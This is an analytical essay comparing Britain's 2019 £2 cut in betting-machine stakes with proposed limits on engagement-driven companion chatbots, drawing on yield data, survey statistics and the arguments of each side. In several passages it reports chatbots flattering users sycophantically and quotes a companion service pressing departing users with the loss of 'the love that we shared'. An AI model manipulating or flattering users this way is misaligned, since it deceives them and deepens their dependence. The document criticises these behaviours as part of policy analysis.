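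Chatbot companies are in a much better position because most users have an account and the company can log the time of every message. If someone talks to a companion for five hours a night, the company can see this and could offer help or a limit to that person alone. The second step is therefore the weakest of the five for chatbots. It still holds in part, because hours of use do not reveal who is suffering and a company that earns money from engagement has little reason to look.

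Competition makes that second problem worse. Bernstein argues that a company with a safer, less addictive product loses users to rivals, so the law should set a minimum standard for all companies. This is a good argument for regulation but a weaker one for a universal cap, since a law could instead require every company to watch for heavy use and respond to it.

Before cutting the maximum stake on betting machines, the government tried to help players control themselves. Its 2015 rule on stakes above £50 had the stated aim of helping people "stay in control". DCMS found that only about 5% to 7% of sessions used a verified account, despite heavy marketing, and that staff authorised higher stakes in about 1%. The Campaign for Fairer Gambling's *Assessing the impact of a light touch on FOBTs* asked whether the minister would be happy as long as gamblers kept losing but thought they were in control.

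The low take-up is weaker evidence than it looks, because many players avoided the tool by keeping their stakes under £50. They did respond to a restriction on the stake, which if anything supports a cap.

Self-control seems at least as weak a safeguard for chatbots. The usual way to encourage it is a notice that the chatbot is not human. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, reports that users interviewed about emotional support from chatbots already knew this and found comfort in the conversations anyway. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use and found accounts of relapse and of conflict with the rest of users' lives. Because they selected entries about addictive use, their study shows what the problem is like for some people but not how common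 it is.

A chatbot can also discourage a user from stopping in a way that a roulette machine cannot. Shen and colleagues quote a warning from Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, that users deleting their accounts would lose "the love that we shared", among other things.

### What a cap costs everyone else

Wardle noted that problem gamblers were more likely than others to bet often at the highest stakes, so a lower maximum was bound to affect them most. But £2 was low enough to affect many other people too. As Crouch said, it reached the greatest proportion of problem gamblers, but the lowest limit on offer will always do that, and it will also restrict the most players without a gambling problem. The claim that a cap mainly affects heavy users fits a £30 limit better than the £2 limit ministers chose.

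The ministry admitted that players without a gambling problem might lose some enjoyment. It expected the gambling industry to lose £540 million a year, after allowing for customers who moved to other forms of gambling, and used lost revenue as a proxy for the loss to consumers too. The Regulatory Policy Committee pointed out that this probably overstated consumers' loss, because money that bookmakers no longer win stays with the players. A player loses only the value of the enjoyment beyond its price. Someone who values an evening on the machine at £25 and expects to lose £20 is £5 worse off if a cap spoils the evening.

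The benefits were even harder to estimate. One consultancy estimated that the cut would reduce harm by between £430 million and £1.3 billion a year, but the ministry could not check the calculation and gave the benefits no monetary value. The committee asked for stronger evidence on how problem gamblers would behave. When an MP asked Crouch how far the problem-gambling rate would fall, she began by giving the number of problem gamblers who played the machines. Ministers therefore acted on good data about losses and a plausible explanation of how the cut would reduce harm, but without a reliable forecast of the size of the effect.

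Whether a chatbot limit would spare light users depends on what it limits. A two-hour daily cap would spare them, but a limit on memory would affect everybody. A user who mentioned a bereavement on Monday might have to explain it again on Tuesday, however little time they spent on the app. A ban on flattery would also apply from the first message, though most light users would probably not miss the flattery much.

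### Choosing the number

A limit on minutes or notifications would be nearly as easy to enforce as the £2 stake limit, but it is harder to know where to set it. For betting machines, ministers were able to compare session losses at different stakes and copy an existing £2 limit on similar machines. Lawmakers have no comparable figures for harm at one, two or four hours of conversation a day.

Oduro, of the research institute Data & Society, recommends "time-based downshifts to reduce engagement intensity" for users of all ages. Of these chatbot proposals, this is probably the closest to the stake cut, since it would make the product less intense without withdrawing it. She does not say when a downshift should happen or how large it should be. A regulator could still pick a cautious number and revise it, but would be guessing more than the British government was in 2018.

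### Paternalism

An adult who can afford £20 spins, or who likes talking to a chatbot until three in the morning, may reasonably ask why the law should restrict them for someone else's sake. Supporters of the stake cut could answer that gambling losses also harm people other than the gambler. Crouch had met relatives of a young man who killed himself, and the consultancy estimated that users of these machines impose £1.5 billion in costs on themselves, their families and their wider networks. Heavy chatbot use may also hurt families, for example when a parent withdraws from them, but nobody can put a figure on that harm as they can on unpaid rent.

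Pataranutaporn and Mahari, in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, question whether people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with an AI system, "especially when for many the alternative is nothing at all". This is also an argument against a cap, because people with no other company may lose the most from one.

Bernstein expects complaints about the "nanny state" and replies that a so-called ban is really a recall, which obliges the manufacturer to fix the product. This sensibly makes the manufacturer responsible, but an adult who wants the recalled version still can't have it. Her strictest measures are for children. For adults, she sees promise in a duty of loyalty, which would stop companies from putting engagement ahead of their users' well-being.

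Applying the rules only to minors avoids most of the objection but leaves adults unprotected. Gonzalez herself said in 2025 that vulnerable people of all ages use companion chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* criticises Character.AI's ban on under-18s because adults have the same psychological vulnerabilities and still get a product built for engagement. The British government later compromised on online slot games, limiting stakes to £2 for people aged 18 to 24 and £5 for older adults. Its *Government response to consultation on proposals* gives less disruption to unharmed gamblers as one reason.

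A rule is easiest to defend against the charge of paternalism when it removes pressure that the user never asked for. A player who stakes £20 has chosen to do so, but few people choose to have an app plead with them when they try to leave. If the law banned those pleas, adults could still talk for as long as they liked. A two-hour limit on adults would override a choice they had made, so it would need much better evidence of harm.

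## The case against product limits, and the case for other measures

People oppose product limits for different reasons. Some think a cap takes away something people value and drives some of them to worse products. Others accept that the product does harm but would prefer measures aimed at the person at risk, or at the goal the product's makers pursue.

### The £2 limit as a ban

Snowdon (2021), in *A Safer Bet*, describes the £2 limit as "de facto prohibition" of the betting terminals. Christopher Snowdon is head of lifestyle economics at the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank, and his argument turns on how roulette differs from a slot machine. A slot player stakes £2 hoping for a jackpot, but a roulette player who puts £2 on red can win only £2. Casino tables typically have a minimum stake of £5 or £10, and Snowdon thinks many players find anything below £5 too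 dull to bother with. (They could still put £2 on a single number and win £70, so the limit did not remove all the excitement.)

He reports that the number of B2 machines in betting shops fell from 32,661 to 1,003 after the cut, while B3 machines rose from 114 to 28,655. The combined total fell by only about 10%, so machine gambling continued on the high street after high-stakes roulette had gone. Since the old terminals already offered B3 games, many of the "new" machines were probably the same cabinets, legally reclassified.

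Snowdon would accept a stake limit set "several standard deviations from the mean", where almost nobody would notice it. Such a limit would preserve nearly all the enjoyment but do little about the losses that worried ministers, since players were losing more than £1,000 even at stakes of £5 and £10.

The IEA raises funds from gambling companies, according to TruePublica's *Revealed*, which reposts an investigation by the news outlet Unearthed. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations, records an £8,000 gift to the IEA from the National Casino Industry Forum in 2012, after the IEA published a discussion paper by Snowdon. But casinos competed with betting shops, and Snowdon lists casino businesses among the supporters of the stake cut. The campaign for the cut also had private money behind it. By 2017, Derek Webb, who invented the casino game three card poker,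 had spent £3 million of his own on it.

### Where people go instead

The Association of British Bookmakers, the betting shops' trade body, predicted in May 2018 that the cut would close more than 4,000 shops and put 21,000 people out of work. It also said the cut would "simply shift people" to forms of gambling with less human contact, according to Riddle's *FOBT*, a report for Racing TV. The association's members stood to lose revenue. Arcades competed with betting shops, and Bacta, the trade body for amusement machines, welcomed the cut.

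Snowdon worries most about unlicensed websites, which ignore British limits. He cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 4.5% of British online gamblers had used an unlicensed operator in the past year and 44% knew of at least one such site. He also cites Swedish estimates that licensed companies took more than 95% of online betting on horse racing, lotteries and bingo, but only 72% to 78% of online casino play. These figures show that gamblers can find unlicensed sites and that casino players are more willing than others to use them, but not that a stake limit drives people to those sites, because neither source compares the same players before and after a limit.

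The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) made the same argument about chatbots when it asked Governor Hochul to veto New York's bill. It warned that the bill could push minors towards foreign-operated companions or "underground/gray-market" services, but did not estimate how many would move. The danger is plausible, because a teenager can often switch to another chatbot in minutes for free.

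Even so, displacement has to be quite large, or the substitute quite bad, before a cap does more harm than good. Suppose that people who stay with the capped product suffer a fraction *r* of the harm they suffered before, and that the substitute is *k* times as harmful as the original. If a fraction *d* of users switch, the cap increases total harm only when:

**d × k + (1 − d) × r > 1**

If the cap halves the harm to users who stay and the substitute is twice as harmful as the original product, the cap increases total harm only when more than a third of users switch. If the substitute is no more harmful than the original, the cap can't increase total harm however many users switch. This calculation treats all users alike, and the threshold would be lower if the most vulnerable were also the most likely to switch. The objection therefore depends on which users switch and how much worse off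 they are, as well as how many switch.

### Tutors, reading aids and flattery

A cap can also make a product less useful to people who keep using it. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo of 9 May 2026, objects that an earlier version of New York's bill would have covered tutoring tools, language apps and accessibility aids. Under that version, an AI tutor that told a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer" would have been offering an unsafe feature. The council argues that children from poorer households would lose most, because some use AI in place of a private tutor. The council lobbies for its member companies (*The Business Council Government Affairs Team*, 2026).

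Legislators met some of these objections. The bill Gonzalez introduced in January would have barred a chatbot from calling itself "I", "my" or "me", making even a shopping assistant awkward to use. The law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the passed bill includes no such ban. The final version dropped individuals' right to sue, which the council had opposed, and added an exemption for research and technical assistance.

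That exemption probably does not cover most tutoring chatbots. It excludes chatbots that can go off topic, so a maths tutor that will also chat about football does not qualify. It is also unclear whether tutoring counts as research or technical assistance.

The memory limit poses a more specific problem for accessibility tools because it covers information about a user's health. Read literally, it would prevent a reading aid from using what a pupil told it the day before about her dyslexia. A parent or teacher could perhaps enter the information instead, because the limit covers only what the chatbot acquired from the user.

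Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a setting that would answer much of this complaint. It would keep a chatbot's informational uses but stop it from expressing emotions, forming bonds or promising loyalty. A tutoring chatbot could then correct an essay and explain the mistakes without pretending to be a friend. This would work for most pupils, but CCIA says some special-education tools use emotional engagement to motivate learners, and the setting would take that away. It also would not help people who value the companionship itself.

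In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) defends even flattery. She cites a study in *Science* which found that people prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad, and concludes that removing the flattery would remove much of what draws people to chatbots. ITIF lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in *Our Supporters* among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year.

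That finding supports the other side at least as well. If people like a feature that gives them bad advice, their liking it is poor evidence that it does them good. The Daily Signal's *Research Sheds Light on the Promise and Peril of AI* quotes Stanford researchers, apparently on the same study, who found that one exchange with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to repair a quarrel and more convinced that they were right. (The participants were not schoolchildren, so the result may not carry over to the group that New York's law protects.)

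### Checking the gambler instead of the game

Snowdon wants online operators to use their data to spot signs of trouble, such as chasing losses or playing late at night, and then phone the customer, cap their spending or suspend the account. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that nothing can stop a pathological gambler from losing too much. If a phone call or a suspended account can prevent harm, a lower maximum stake might too.

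Britain is now introducing a measure of this general kind. The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (7 July 2026) announced checks on customers whose net deposits pass a threshold. The operator asks a credit reference agency about the customer, who does not have to supply documents. The agency returns an overall rating and information on defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears and debt management plans. If there are signs of financial difficulty, the operator decides how to respond, for example by sending less marketing or helping the customer set a deposit limit.

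| Stage | Customers aged 25 and over | Under-25s and other high-risk groups |
|---|---|---|
| First stage (largest operators only) | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final stage | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

The case for targeting is strong in theory. The Commission found that high-spending customers were two to five times as likely as other consumers to have defaulted on a debt in the past year. Even at the final stage, fewer than 3% of accounts would need a check, and in the pilot 97% of such accounts could be checked without any documents. Targeting would therefore affect far fewer people than a £2 limit on every player.

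It also leaves many losses unchecked. In the first stage, a 40-year-old could deposit £4,900 a day for 30 days, £147,000 in all, without triggering a check, though operators must still watch for other signs of harm. Even at the final stage, someone who deposited £230 a week would stay just under the 90-day threshold, and many people cannot afford to lose that much. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, replies for the Commission that operators should see credit data only at higher levels of spending because it is sensitive. The final threshold is about £1,000 a month. In 2020 the Social Market Foundation, another think tank, proposed that customers should have to show they could afford to spend more than £100 a month.

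The checks are also weak for now, because the Commission will not punish operators in the early stages for failing to act on a result. It has not set a start date either. More than two and a half years have passed since the industry gained access to credit data for a pilot at the end of 2023, whereas the stake cut took effect less than eleven months after it was announced.

The Betting and Gaming Council, which represents operators, objects that the Commission has not published a full evaluation of the pilot or shown that the data is reliable, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Gambling Commission to Introduce Financial Risk Assessments for High-Spending Customers*. Rhodes says that when credit agencies disagree, it is most likely because one has underestimated the customer's difficulties or because they update their records at different times. The demand for a published evaluation is fair, but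 operators have a financial interest in the outcome because high spenders, as Rhodes acknowledges, provide a significant share of their revenue.

A deposit limit leaves the choice with the gambler. AlienWP's *UK Gambling Commission extends deposit limit deadline to September 2026* reports that operators had until 30 September 2026 to standardise these limits and make them as prominent as their other financial tools. Under the new rules, the limit applies to the money a customer pays in, without subtracting winnings. This makes the tool clearer, but it helps only people who set a limit and stick to it.

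### Age checks, parents and crisis protocols

For chatbots, Ambrose favours measures that respond to the user. She wants phones and computers to carry a "child flag" that a parent would set once and apps would have to check. She also wants parents to control time limits, rewards and sycophantic language, and she supports crisis protocols that refer suicidal users to help.

Some companies already do part of this. Ambrose reports that Meta keeps teenagers away from its AI characters unless a parent approves. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as the account's age and the times of day it is used, then gives suspected minors a filtered version of ChatGPT. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie.

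Ambrose opposes time limits set by government because they override parents, probably invite free-speech lawsuits and are easy to evade. A child can open a second account or borrow a friend's. Children can evade a parent's limit in the same ways, so the evasion objection applies to time limits in general.

California's law is closer to her position than it looks, because parents can lift its two-hour limit. The main difference is that a child whose parents do nothing keeps the limit under California's law but never gets one under a purely optional system. Only about one betting-machine session in 20 used a verified account despite heavy marketing, so the default probably matters more than the quality of the controls.

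None of these measures would identify an adult whose chatbot use is making them ill. Age checks identify children, and a crisis protocol responds only once somebody shows signs of suicidal thinking. Credit reference agencies learn from lenders, independently of the bookmaker, when a gambler stops paying their debts, but there is no equivalent for chatbot use. A chatbot company could look for signs of dependence in conversations, but it would be analysing its users' most private messages and assessing its own product. Measures aimed at individuals can therefore supplement a cap for chatbots, but so far they are a poor replacement for one.

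### Changing what the chatbot learns to do

Another proposal is to train chatbots to help users instead of to keep them engaged. For example, if someone asked for help with a difficult talk with their boss, the developer could ask a week later how it went and train the chatbot to give the kinds of advice that worked.

Removing the reward for engagement from a chatbot's training has one large advantage over capping a single feature. If notifications are banned but the reward remains, training may make the chatbot clingier in conversation instead, even if no one intends it. Without the reward, training no longer pushes the model towards such substitutes.

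Benefit is hard to measure. Few users will answer a question a week later, and how a talk with a boss went will depend heavily on the boss. Relying on self-reports may also lead developers to make chatbots flattering again. Participants in the Stanford study became surer they were right, so they might well have told a developer that the flattering chatbot had helped them.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it did not measure success by time spent or clicks and cared more about whether users did what they came for. It admitted that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable, and said it had reversed the update and changed how it used feedback. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

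In the same statement, OpenAI said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. So OpenAI disclaimed the length of visits as a measure of success but still tracked something close to the number of visits. People may return because the last answer was useful or because they have become dependent, and the figure alone doesn't show which. The statement also concerns how OpenAI measures success, which is not quite the same as what it trains the model on.

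A year later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that people want AI to "give time back" or improve their time together. This does not commit OpenAI to doing either.

Outsiders can do little to check such statements. The closest check is the independent audit that California will require of chatbot developers, according to the Associated Press, but it covers risks to children and its report stays confidential. The lawsuit in which eight states accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults might make internal metrics public if it proceeds far enough.

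Sycophancy is easier to audit, because a tester needs only the finished chatbot. The tester can ask a factual question, ask it again while claiming to believe a wrong answer, and count how often the chatbot agrees. Ambrose cites research by Anthropic that found 9% of its chatbot's answers were sycophantic. She offers this as reassurance, but Anthropic was measuring its own product, and at that rate a person who reads 50 replies a day would see four or five sycophantic ones. An independent auditor could run the same test on every company's model and publish the results.

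Georgetown Law (2025) also suggests changing the incentives inside the company. Its proposals include keeping decisions about model safety separate from revenue, making named executives responsible for sycophancy, and judging staff performance on safety as well as growth. Without such changes, a developer that promises to train for users' benefit will still have a commercial reason to favour engagement. A cap is cruder, but a regulator can at least check whether a company has complied.

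### Where the sides divide

Better evidence could settle much of this dispute. The disagreements come down to five questions.

1. *Did the 2019 cut reduce gambling harm?* Supporters expected fewer ruinous losses. Snowdon wrote two years later that nobody was claiming a fall in the number of problem gamblers.
2. *When a rule caps one feature, do the features left free take its place?* B3 games allow a £2 bet every 2.5 seconds, so a roulette player who switched to them could bet far more often than before.
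3. *Do engagement-tuned chatbots harm their users, and through which features?* The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) associates emotional risks with sycophancy, human-like design, prolonged conversations and weak ways of ending them. A cap on the wrong one would achieve little.
4. *What do people do when someone restricts a companion or limits their time on a product?* They may get their evenings back, move to another app or lose a source of comfort.
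5. *How much is a conversation like a bet?* The less alike they are, the less the gambling evidence can predict about chatbots, even if the stake cut worked exactly as its supporters hoped.

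## Whether the 2019 cut reduced gambling harm

The lower stake limit immediately and sharply reduced what people lost on betting-shop machines. Some of that money went to other gambling, but probably well under three quarters of it. Nobody has measured how much harm the cut prevented. The government had no plan to measure it, and the pandemic closed the shops less than a year after the cut.

### Losses on the machines

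The Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2020) shows that gross gambling yield from B2 machines fell by 99% in the first full year at the lower stake (April 2019 to March 2020), from about £1.17 billion to £12.1 million. Very few people played roulette on the machines at the new limit of £2 a spin.

The ministry had not expected this. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee, it assumed that between 40% and 68% of players betting above £2 would accept the lower stake, depending on how much they had been betting. It forecast that the terminals' yield would fall by £980 million from £1.8 billion. About 30% of the original yield came from B3 games, leaving roughly £1.26 billion from B2 games. So the ministry expected B2 games to still earn at least £280 million a year, more than 20 times what they actually earned. Snowdon's description of the cut as a de facto prohibition was closer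 to what happened.

Many players moved to B3 games in the same shops. Subtracting B2 yield from the shops' total machine yield leaves about £660 million in 2018/19 and £1.06 billion in 2019/20. This assumes all B2 yield came from betting shops, which is nearly true because casinos had only 191 of the 33,611 machines. Players therefore lost about £1.15 billion less on B2 games and £400 million more on other machine games, a net fall of about £750 million, or 41%. If 1.5 million people played the terminals, as Crouch's figures imply, they each lost an average of £500 less a year, with most of the reduction among people who used to bet well above £2.

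Snowdon's blog post *FOBTs* (Velvet Glove, Iron Fist, 2022) gives a much larger rise in B3 play, with B3 yield in betting shops growing from £158 million in 2017/18 to £1.1 billion in 2021/22. The £158 million seems to leave out most of the B3 games that people already played on terminals classed as B2, so the comparison exaggerates the switch to B3.

The timing is strong evidence that the law caused the fall. The Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (May 2020), an earlier edition of the official figures, covers the year to September 2019, which had six months at each limit. B2 yield in that year was £624 million, slightly more than half of the previous figure, so it must have collapsed almost as soon as the limit changed. Total machine yield in betting shops was £361 million lower than a year earlier in the first six months after the cut and £390 million lower in the next six, so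 players were evidently not drifting back to the machines.

Very little of this fall was due to Covid-19. Shops closed on 20 March 2020 and lost 11 days of trade, which would have brought in about £33 million at that year's average rate. Without the closure, the fall would have been about 39%.

The table extends the series with three later editions of the Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics*: the 2020/21 edition and those published in 2022 and 2025. For the latest year, the online and arcade figures come from Evans (2026), *UK gambling yield up 4% to £17.5bn*, and the number of shops comes from Tupikova (2026), *Gambling Commission*. Adult gaming centres are arcades for over-18s, which also have B3 machines.

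| Year to March | Yield from machines in betting shops | Betting shops | Yield from online casino games | Yield of adult gaming centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (last year at £100) | £1.82bn | 8,320 | £3.1bn | £389m |
| 2020 (first year at £2) | £1.08bn | 7,681 | £3.2bn | £425m |
| 2021 (long closures) | £0.47bn | 6,462 | £4.0bn | £233m |
| 2022 | £1.06bn | 6,219 | £3.9bn | £255m |
| 2025 | £1.2bn | 5,825 | £5.0bn | £683m |
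| 2026 | about £1.2bn (estimate) | 5,510 (April to June) | £5.7bn | £761m |

Snowdon calculated that machine yield in betting shops fell by 42% between 2017/18 and 2021/22. In the official figures, it also fell by 42% between 2018/19 and 2021/22. Nearly all of that fall happened before the pandemic.

Part of the fall in the machines' yield has since reversed. In 2024/25 the yield was still about a third below its level before the cut, and because consumer prices had risen by roughly a quarter, the real fall was closer to half. There are now far fewer shops, however. The machines in an average shop took about £219,000 in 2018/19, £140,000 in 2019/20 and £206,000 in 2024/25, so in cash terms the remaining shops have recovered most of what they lost.

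The 2026 estimate is based on one quarter. Gambling Commission data imply that machines at the largest operators yielded about £276 million from January to March 2026. These operators cover about 90% of the market, which suggests an annual total of around £1.2 billion. The Commission's monthly figures add up to 2.9 billion plays for that quarter, so players lost about 9p per play. On slot games that keep 6% to 10% of the money staked, that implies an average stake of between 95p and £1.60.

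### Where the money went

In the week of the cut, The Independent's *Major flaws revealed in government's attempt to tackle 'crack cocaine' gambling machines* reported that the ministry expected £1.3 billion of the £1.8 billion lost on the terminals to move to other forms of gambling. This appears to be a misreading. The ministry forecast a £980 million fall in losses on the terminals and a net loss to the industry of £540 million, so it expected £440 million to move. The £1.3 billion figure seems to include a further £820 million or so that the ministry thought players would go on losing on the terminals.

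Yield from B3 games rose by £435 million across all venues in 2019/20, which is 38% of the fall in B2 yield and almost as much as the ministry expected to move to all other gambling. Online gambling yield rose by another £426 million. If former B2 players accounted for all of both increases, they moved about 75% of their losses to B3 games and online gambling and still lost about £290 million less than before. If the online growth would have happened anyway, they moved 38% and lost about £720 million less.

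The lower share is probably closer to the truth, because online gambling was already growing for other reasons. About £300 million of that year's online increase came from betting on sports and other events, and only a little over £100 million came from casino games, the obvious substitute for a roulette terminal. Snowdon points out that online betting had fallen the year before, so the timing at least fits a shift from the shops. Heather Wardle told The Independent that the industry was already encouraging terminal players to move online. Bookmakers' websites offer both betting and casino games, but most roulette players who went online probably did not take up football betting instead.

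The results for the whole market are similar. Yield from all gambling except lotteries fell by 4.5%, or about £480 million, in the first year. That is close to the £540 million the ministry forecast, although its forecast relied on a badly wrong assumption about roulette. Including lotteries, the total fell by only £84 million, mainly because the National Lottery had a good year, but few people are likely to have replaced £50 roulette bets with lottery tickets.

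Online casino yield has grown by £2.5 billion since 2019/20, to £5.7 billion. That increase is more than double what people lost on B2 machines in the year before the cut, so former B2 players can't account for most of it. The Gambling Commission counted 1.3 million more online gamblers in 2020 than in 2019 and 2.6 million fewer gamblers overall, but lockdowns could explain both changes.

Arcades, or adult gaming centres, are a more plausible destination for players who like machines and cash. They earned £761 million in 2025/26, nearly twice as much as before the cut. But their yield rose by only £36 million in the first year after the cut, and a later revision of the 2019/20 figure eliminated that increase. In 2021/22 they were still earning much less than in 2018/19. Their growth looks more like a post-pandemic boom than the result of many roulette players moving to arcades in April 2019.

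Anyone who did move to an arcade may have less protection there. All betting-shop machines are networked and can alert staff when a player reaches a time or spending limit, according to the Gambling Commission's *Cross venue category B gaming machines data*. Most comparable machines in adult gaming centres are not networked.

The official figures also omit losses on unlicensed websites. If a large share of the losses moved to these sites, gamblers' total losses fell by less than the recorded amount. But losses on these sites would have to have risen by £290 million a year or more to offset the whole fall.

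A pound lost on a B3 slot game may do as much harm as a pound lost on roulette. The Independent noted that a player at full speed loses money about as fast on £2 slot games as on £50 roulette spins. The cut therefore protected people who switched to those games and played them fast much less than the drop from £100 to £2 suggests.

### Forecast and actual closures

Bookmakers relied on a report they had commissioned from the accountants KPMG. It warned of 4,500 shop closures and 20,000 job losses, according to Zarb-Cousin in *Bookies’ warnings to government exposed as false*. Snowdon recalls that Zarb-Cousin, who was on the other side of the debate, predicted only a few hundred closures.

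In the first year, 639 shops closed, followed by 1,219 in the second, when the pandemic kept shops shut for months. By April to June 2026, the total since March 2019 had reached 2,810, or about a third of all betting shops. KPMG's figure was 60% higher than that, even after seven years and a pandemic that closed many shops. Zarb-Cousin's figure was too low even for the first year, unless 639 counts as "a few hundred".

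Not all of these closures were due to the cut. The ministry counted about 8,677 shops in its 2018 assessment, which used figures from March 2017. If the shop count also dates from March 2017, the number of shops was already falling by roughly 180 a year. At that pace, about 1,300 shops would have closed by mid-2026 without any new law. The stake cut, the pandemic and any faster move online would together account for the remaining 1,500 or so closures.

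Estimates of the jobs lost vary more. A little over a year after the cut, Zarb-Cousin estimated that bookmakers employed 4,000 fewer people, and blamed part of the fall on running shops with one member of staff. In 2022 Snowdon suggested a loss of about 13,000 jobs, but he assumed that closing a quarter of the shops had eliminated a quarter of the jobs. Both figures are well below the 20,000 in the forecast.

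The closures make the cut's effects after 2020 harder to assess. When a betting shop shuts, its customers lose convenient access to B3 games and sports betting as well as roulette. If the lower stake made the shop unprofitable, its closure is an indirect effect of the cut, and any fall in gambling that follows comes partly from reduced access rather than smaller bets.

### Police callouts and treatment

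Police callouts to betting shops come closest to directly measuring trouble around the machines. The Guardian's *Curbs on FOBT stakes fuel fewer police callouts to bookmakers* (2020) reports figures obtained under freedom of information law. Callouts fell 38%, from 2,907 in 2018 to 1,803 in 2019, although the £100 limit still applied for the first three months of 2019. The figures exclude one bookmaker that had miscounted its incidents.

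Crouch said the figures proved the cut had reduced violence. The Gambling Commission was more cautious and pointed to better links between shops and police, falling crime and the declining number of shops. The decline in shops explains only a small part of the fall in callouts. Even with the Commission's lowest shop count for 2019, which was 12% below the March figure, callouts per shop fell by about 29%.

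The earlier years are a bigger problem for Crouch's claim. There were 4,060 callouts in 2016 and about 2,340 in 2017 (the second figure is calculated from a percentage in The Guardian). Callouts fell by 42% in 2017, although the maximum stake did not change, then rose by 24% the next year and fell by 38% the year after. With swings that large, the last fall is weak evidence for the claim. Monthly figures would be much more informative, because a sudden drop in April 2019 would be hard to attribute to a gradual improvement in policing.

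I would not expect callouts to capture most of the harm in any case.

 Someone who loses the rent and goes home quietly never appears in the figures.

Treatment and helpline numbers are also a poor guide to harm. In 2019 Mike Chatha, who had worked with problem gamblers for 25 years, told The Independent that Britain had hundreds of thousands of problem gamblers but could treat only about 20,000. With a shortage that large, the number of patients depends mostly on funding. The number of helpline calls depends on how many people know about the helpline. Even a fall in the share of callers who mention betting machines might only mean that the same people were now calling about online slots.

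### Why surveys could not detect a change

The Gambling Commission's surveys put problem gambling at 0.5% of adults in the years to September 2018 and September 2019, 0.6% in 2020, and 0.3% in both 2021 and 2022. The 2022 survey found 11 problem gamblers among 4,018 people, according to Snowdon's Velvet Glove, Iron Fist post.

A halving since the cut sounds impressive, but 11 people are too few to support it. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

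**p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)**

Here *p* is 11/4,018, or 0.27%, and *n* is 4,018. The margin is 0.16 percentage points, which gives a range of 0.11% to 0.44%. The formula is slightly inaccurate for such small counts. An exact method gives 0.14% to 0.49%, or 75,000 to 260,000 people in a population of roughly 53 million adults.

Snowdon gives the margin of error as 1.5 percentage points, which is wrong here because that figure applies to shares near 50%, such as support for a political party. His conclusion still mostly holds. If the 2018 survey was about the same size, it found around 20 problem gamblers, and a gap as large as 20 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten with no real change. The drop from 0.6% to 0.3% between 2020 and 2021 is borderline statistically significant, but betting shops were shut for months during that period.

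The next table shows how large a survey would have to be to detect a fall in problem gambling. It assumes a starting rate of 0.5%, an 80% chance of detecting the fall and the usual 5% significance level.

| True fall in problem gambling | People needed in each of two surveys |
|---|---|
| 10% (from 0.5% to 0.45%) | about 300,000 |
| 20% (to 0.4%) | about 70,000 |
| 50% (to 0.25%) | about 9,400 |
| 70% (to 0.15%) | about 4,200 |

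A survey of 4,000 people could reliably detect a fall only if it was about 70% or more. Nobody could reasonably expect a fall that large from a limit on one type of machine, because many problem gamblers also bet in other ways. The surveys therefore provide no evidence about whether the cut worked.

Surveying only machine players would have been far more efficient. About 12% of them were problem gamblers, so two surveys of 4,000 players could have detected a fall to 10%. Researchers would have needed to interview players before April 2019 and find the same people again afterwards, including those who had stopped playing.

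There is also no general survey that measures only the period between the cut and the pandemic, because questions about problem gambling usually cover the previous 12 months. People who answered in September 2019 were partly describing their behaviour under the old limit. The first people whose answers covered only the new limit were interviewed from April 2020, when the shops were closed.

Recent surveys can't show whether the cut reduced gambling harm. The Gambling Commission's new official survey uses a different method, and its trend data cover only 2023 to 2025, according to SoloAzar's *Great Britain’s 2025 Gambling Survey Reveals Stable Participation and New Long-Term Trends*. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (2026) puts the number of adults with problem gambling at between 1.0 and 1.5 million, or roughly 2% to 3%. *Applying the Canadian Low-Risk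 Gambling Guidelines to Gambling Harm Reduction in England* cites a rate of 0.7% from health surveys in 2016. The later estimate is at least double the earlier one, but much of the difference could come from the change of method.

### The missing evaluation

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the 2019 cut on harm. In 2018 the Regulatory Policy Committee welcomed the ministry's commitment to develop a monitoring and evaluation strategy with the Gambling Commission. A year later, The Independent found that the ministry had done nothing to track how gamblers changed their behaviour and had no plans to. Wardle called this "deeply concerning" and said that researchers needed to talk to the players. The £50 rule of 2015, a much smaller change, was evaluated within two years using machine data, as GambleAware's *FOBT £50 regulation analysis* describes.

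Some institutions have inferred from revenue that harm fell. The University of Birmingham's *Harmful impacts of gambling* credits the cut with a 45% fall in the terminals' yield and "a consequential reduction in gambling-related harm". The reduction is plausible, but the yield figure does not establish it, because it excludes what players then lost elsewhere and does not show whether those who lost less were rich or poor.

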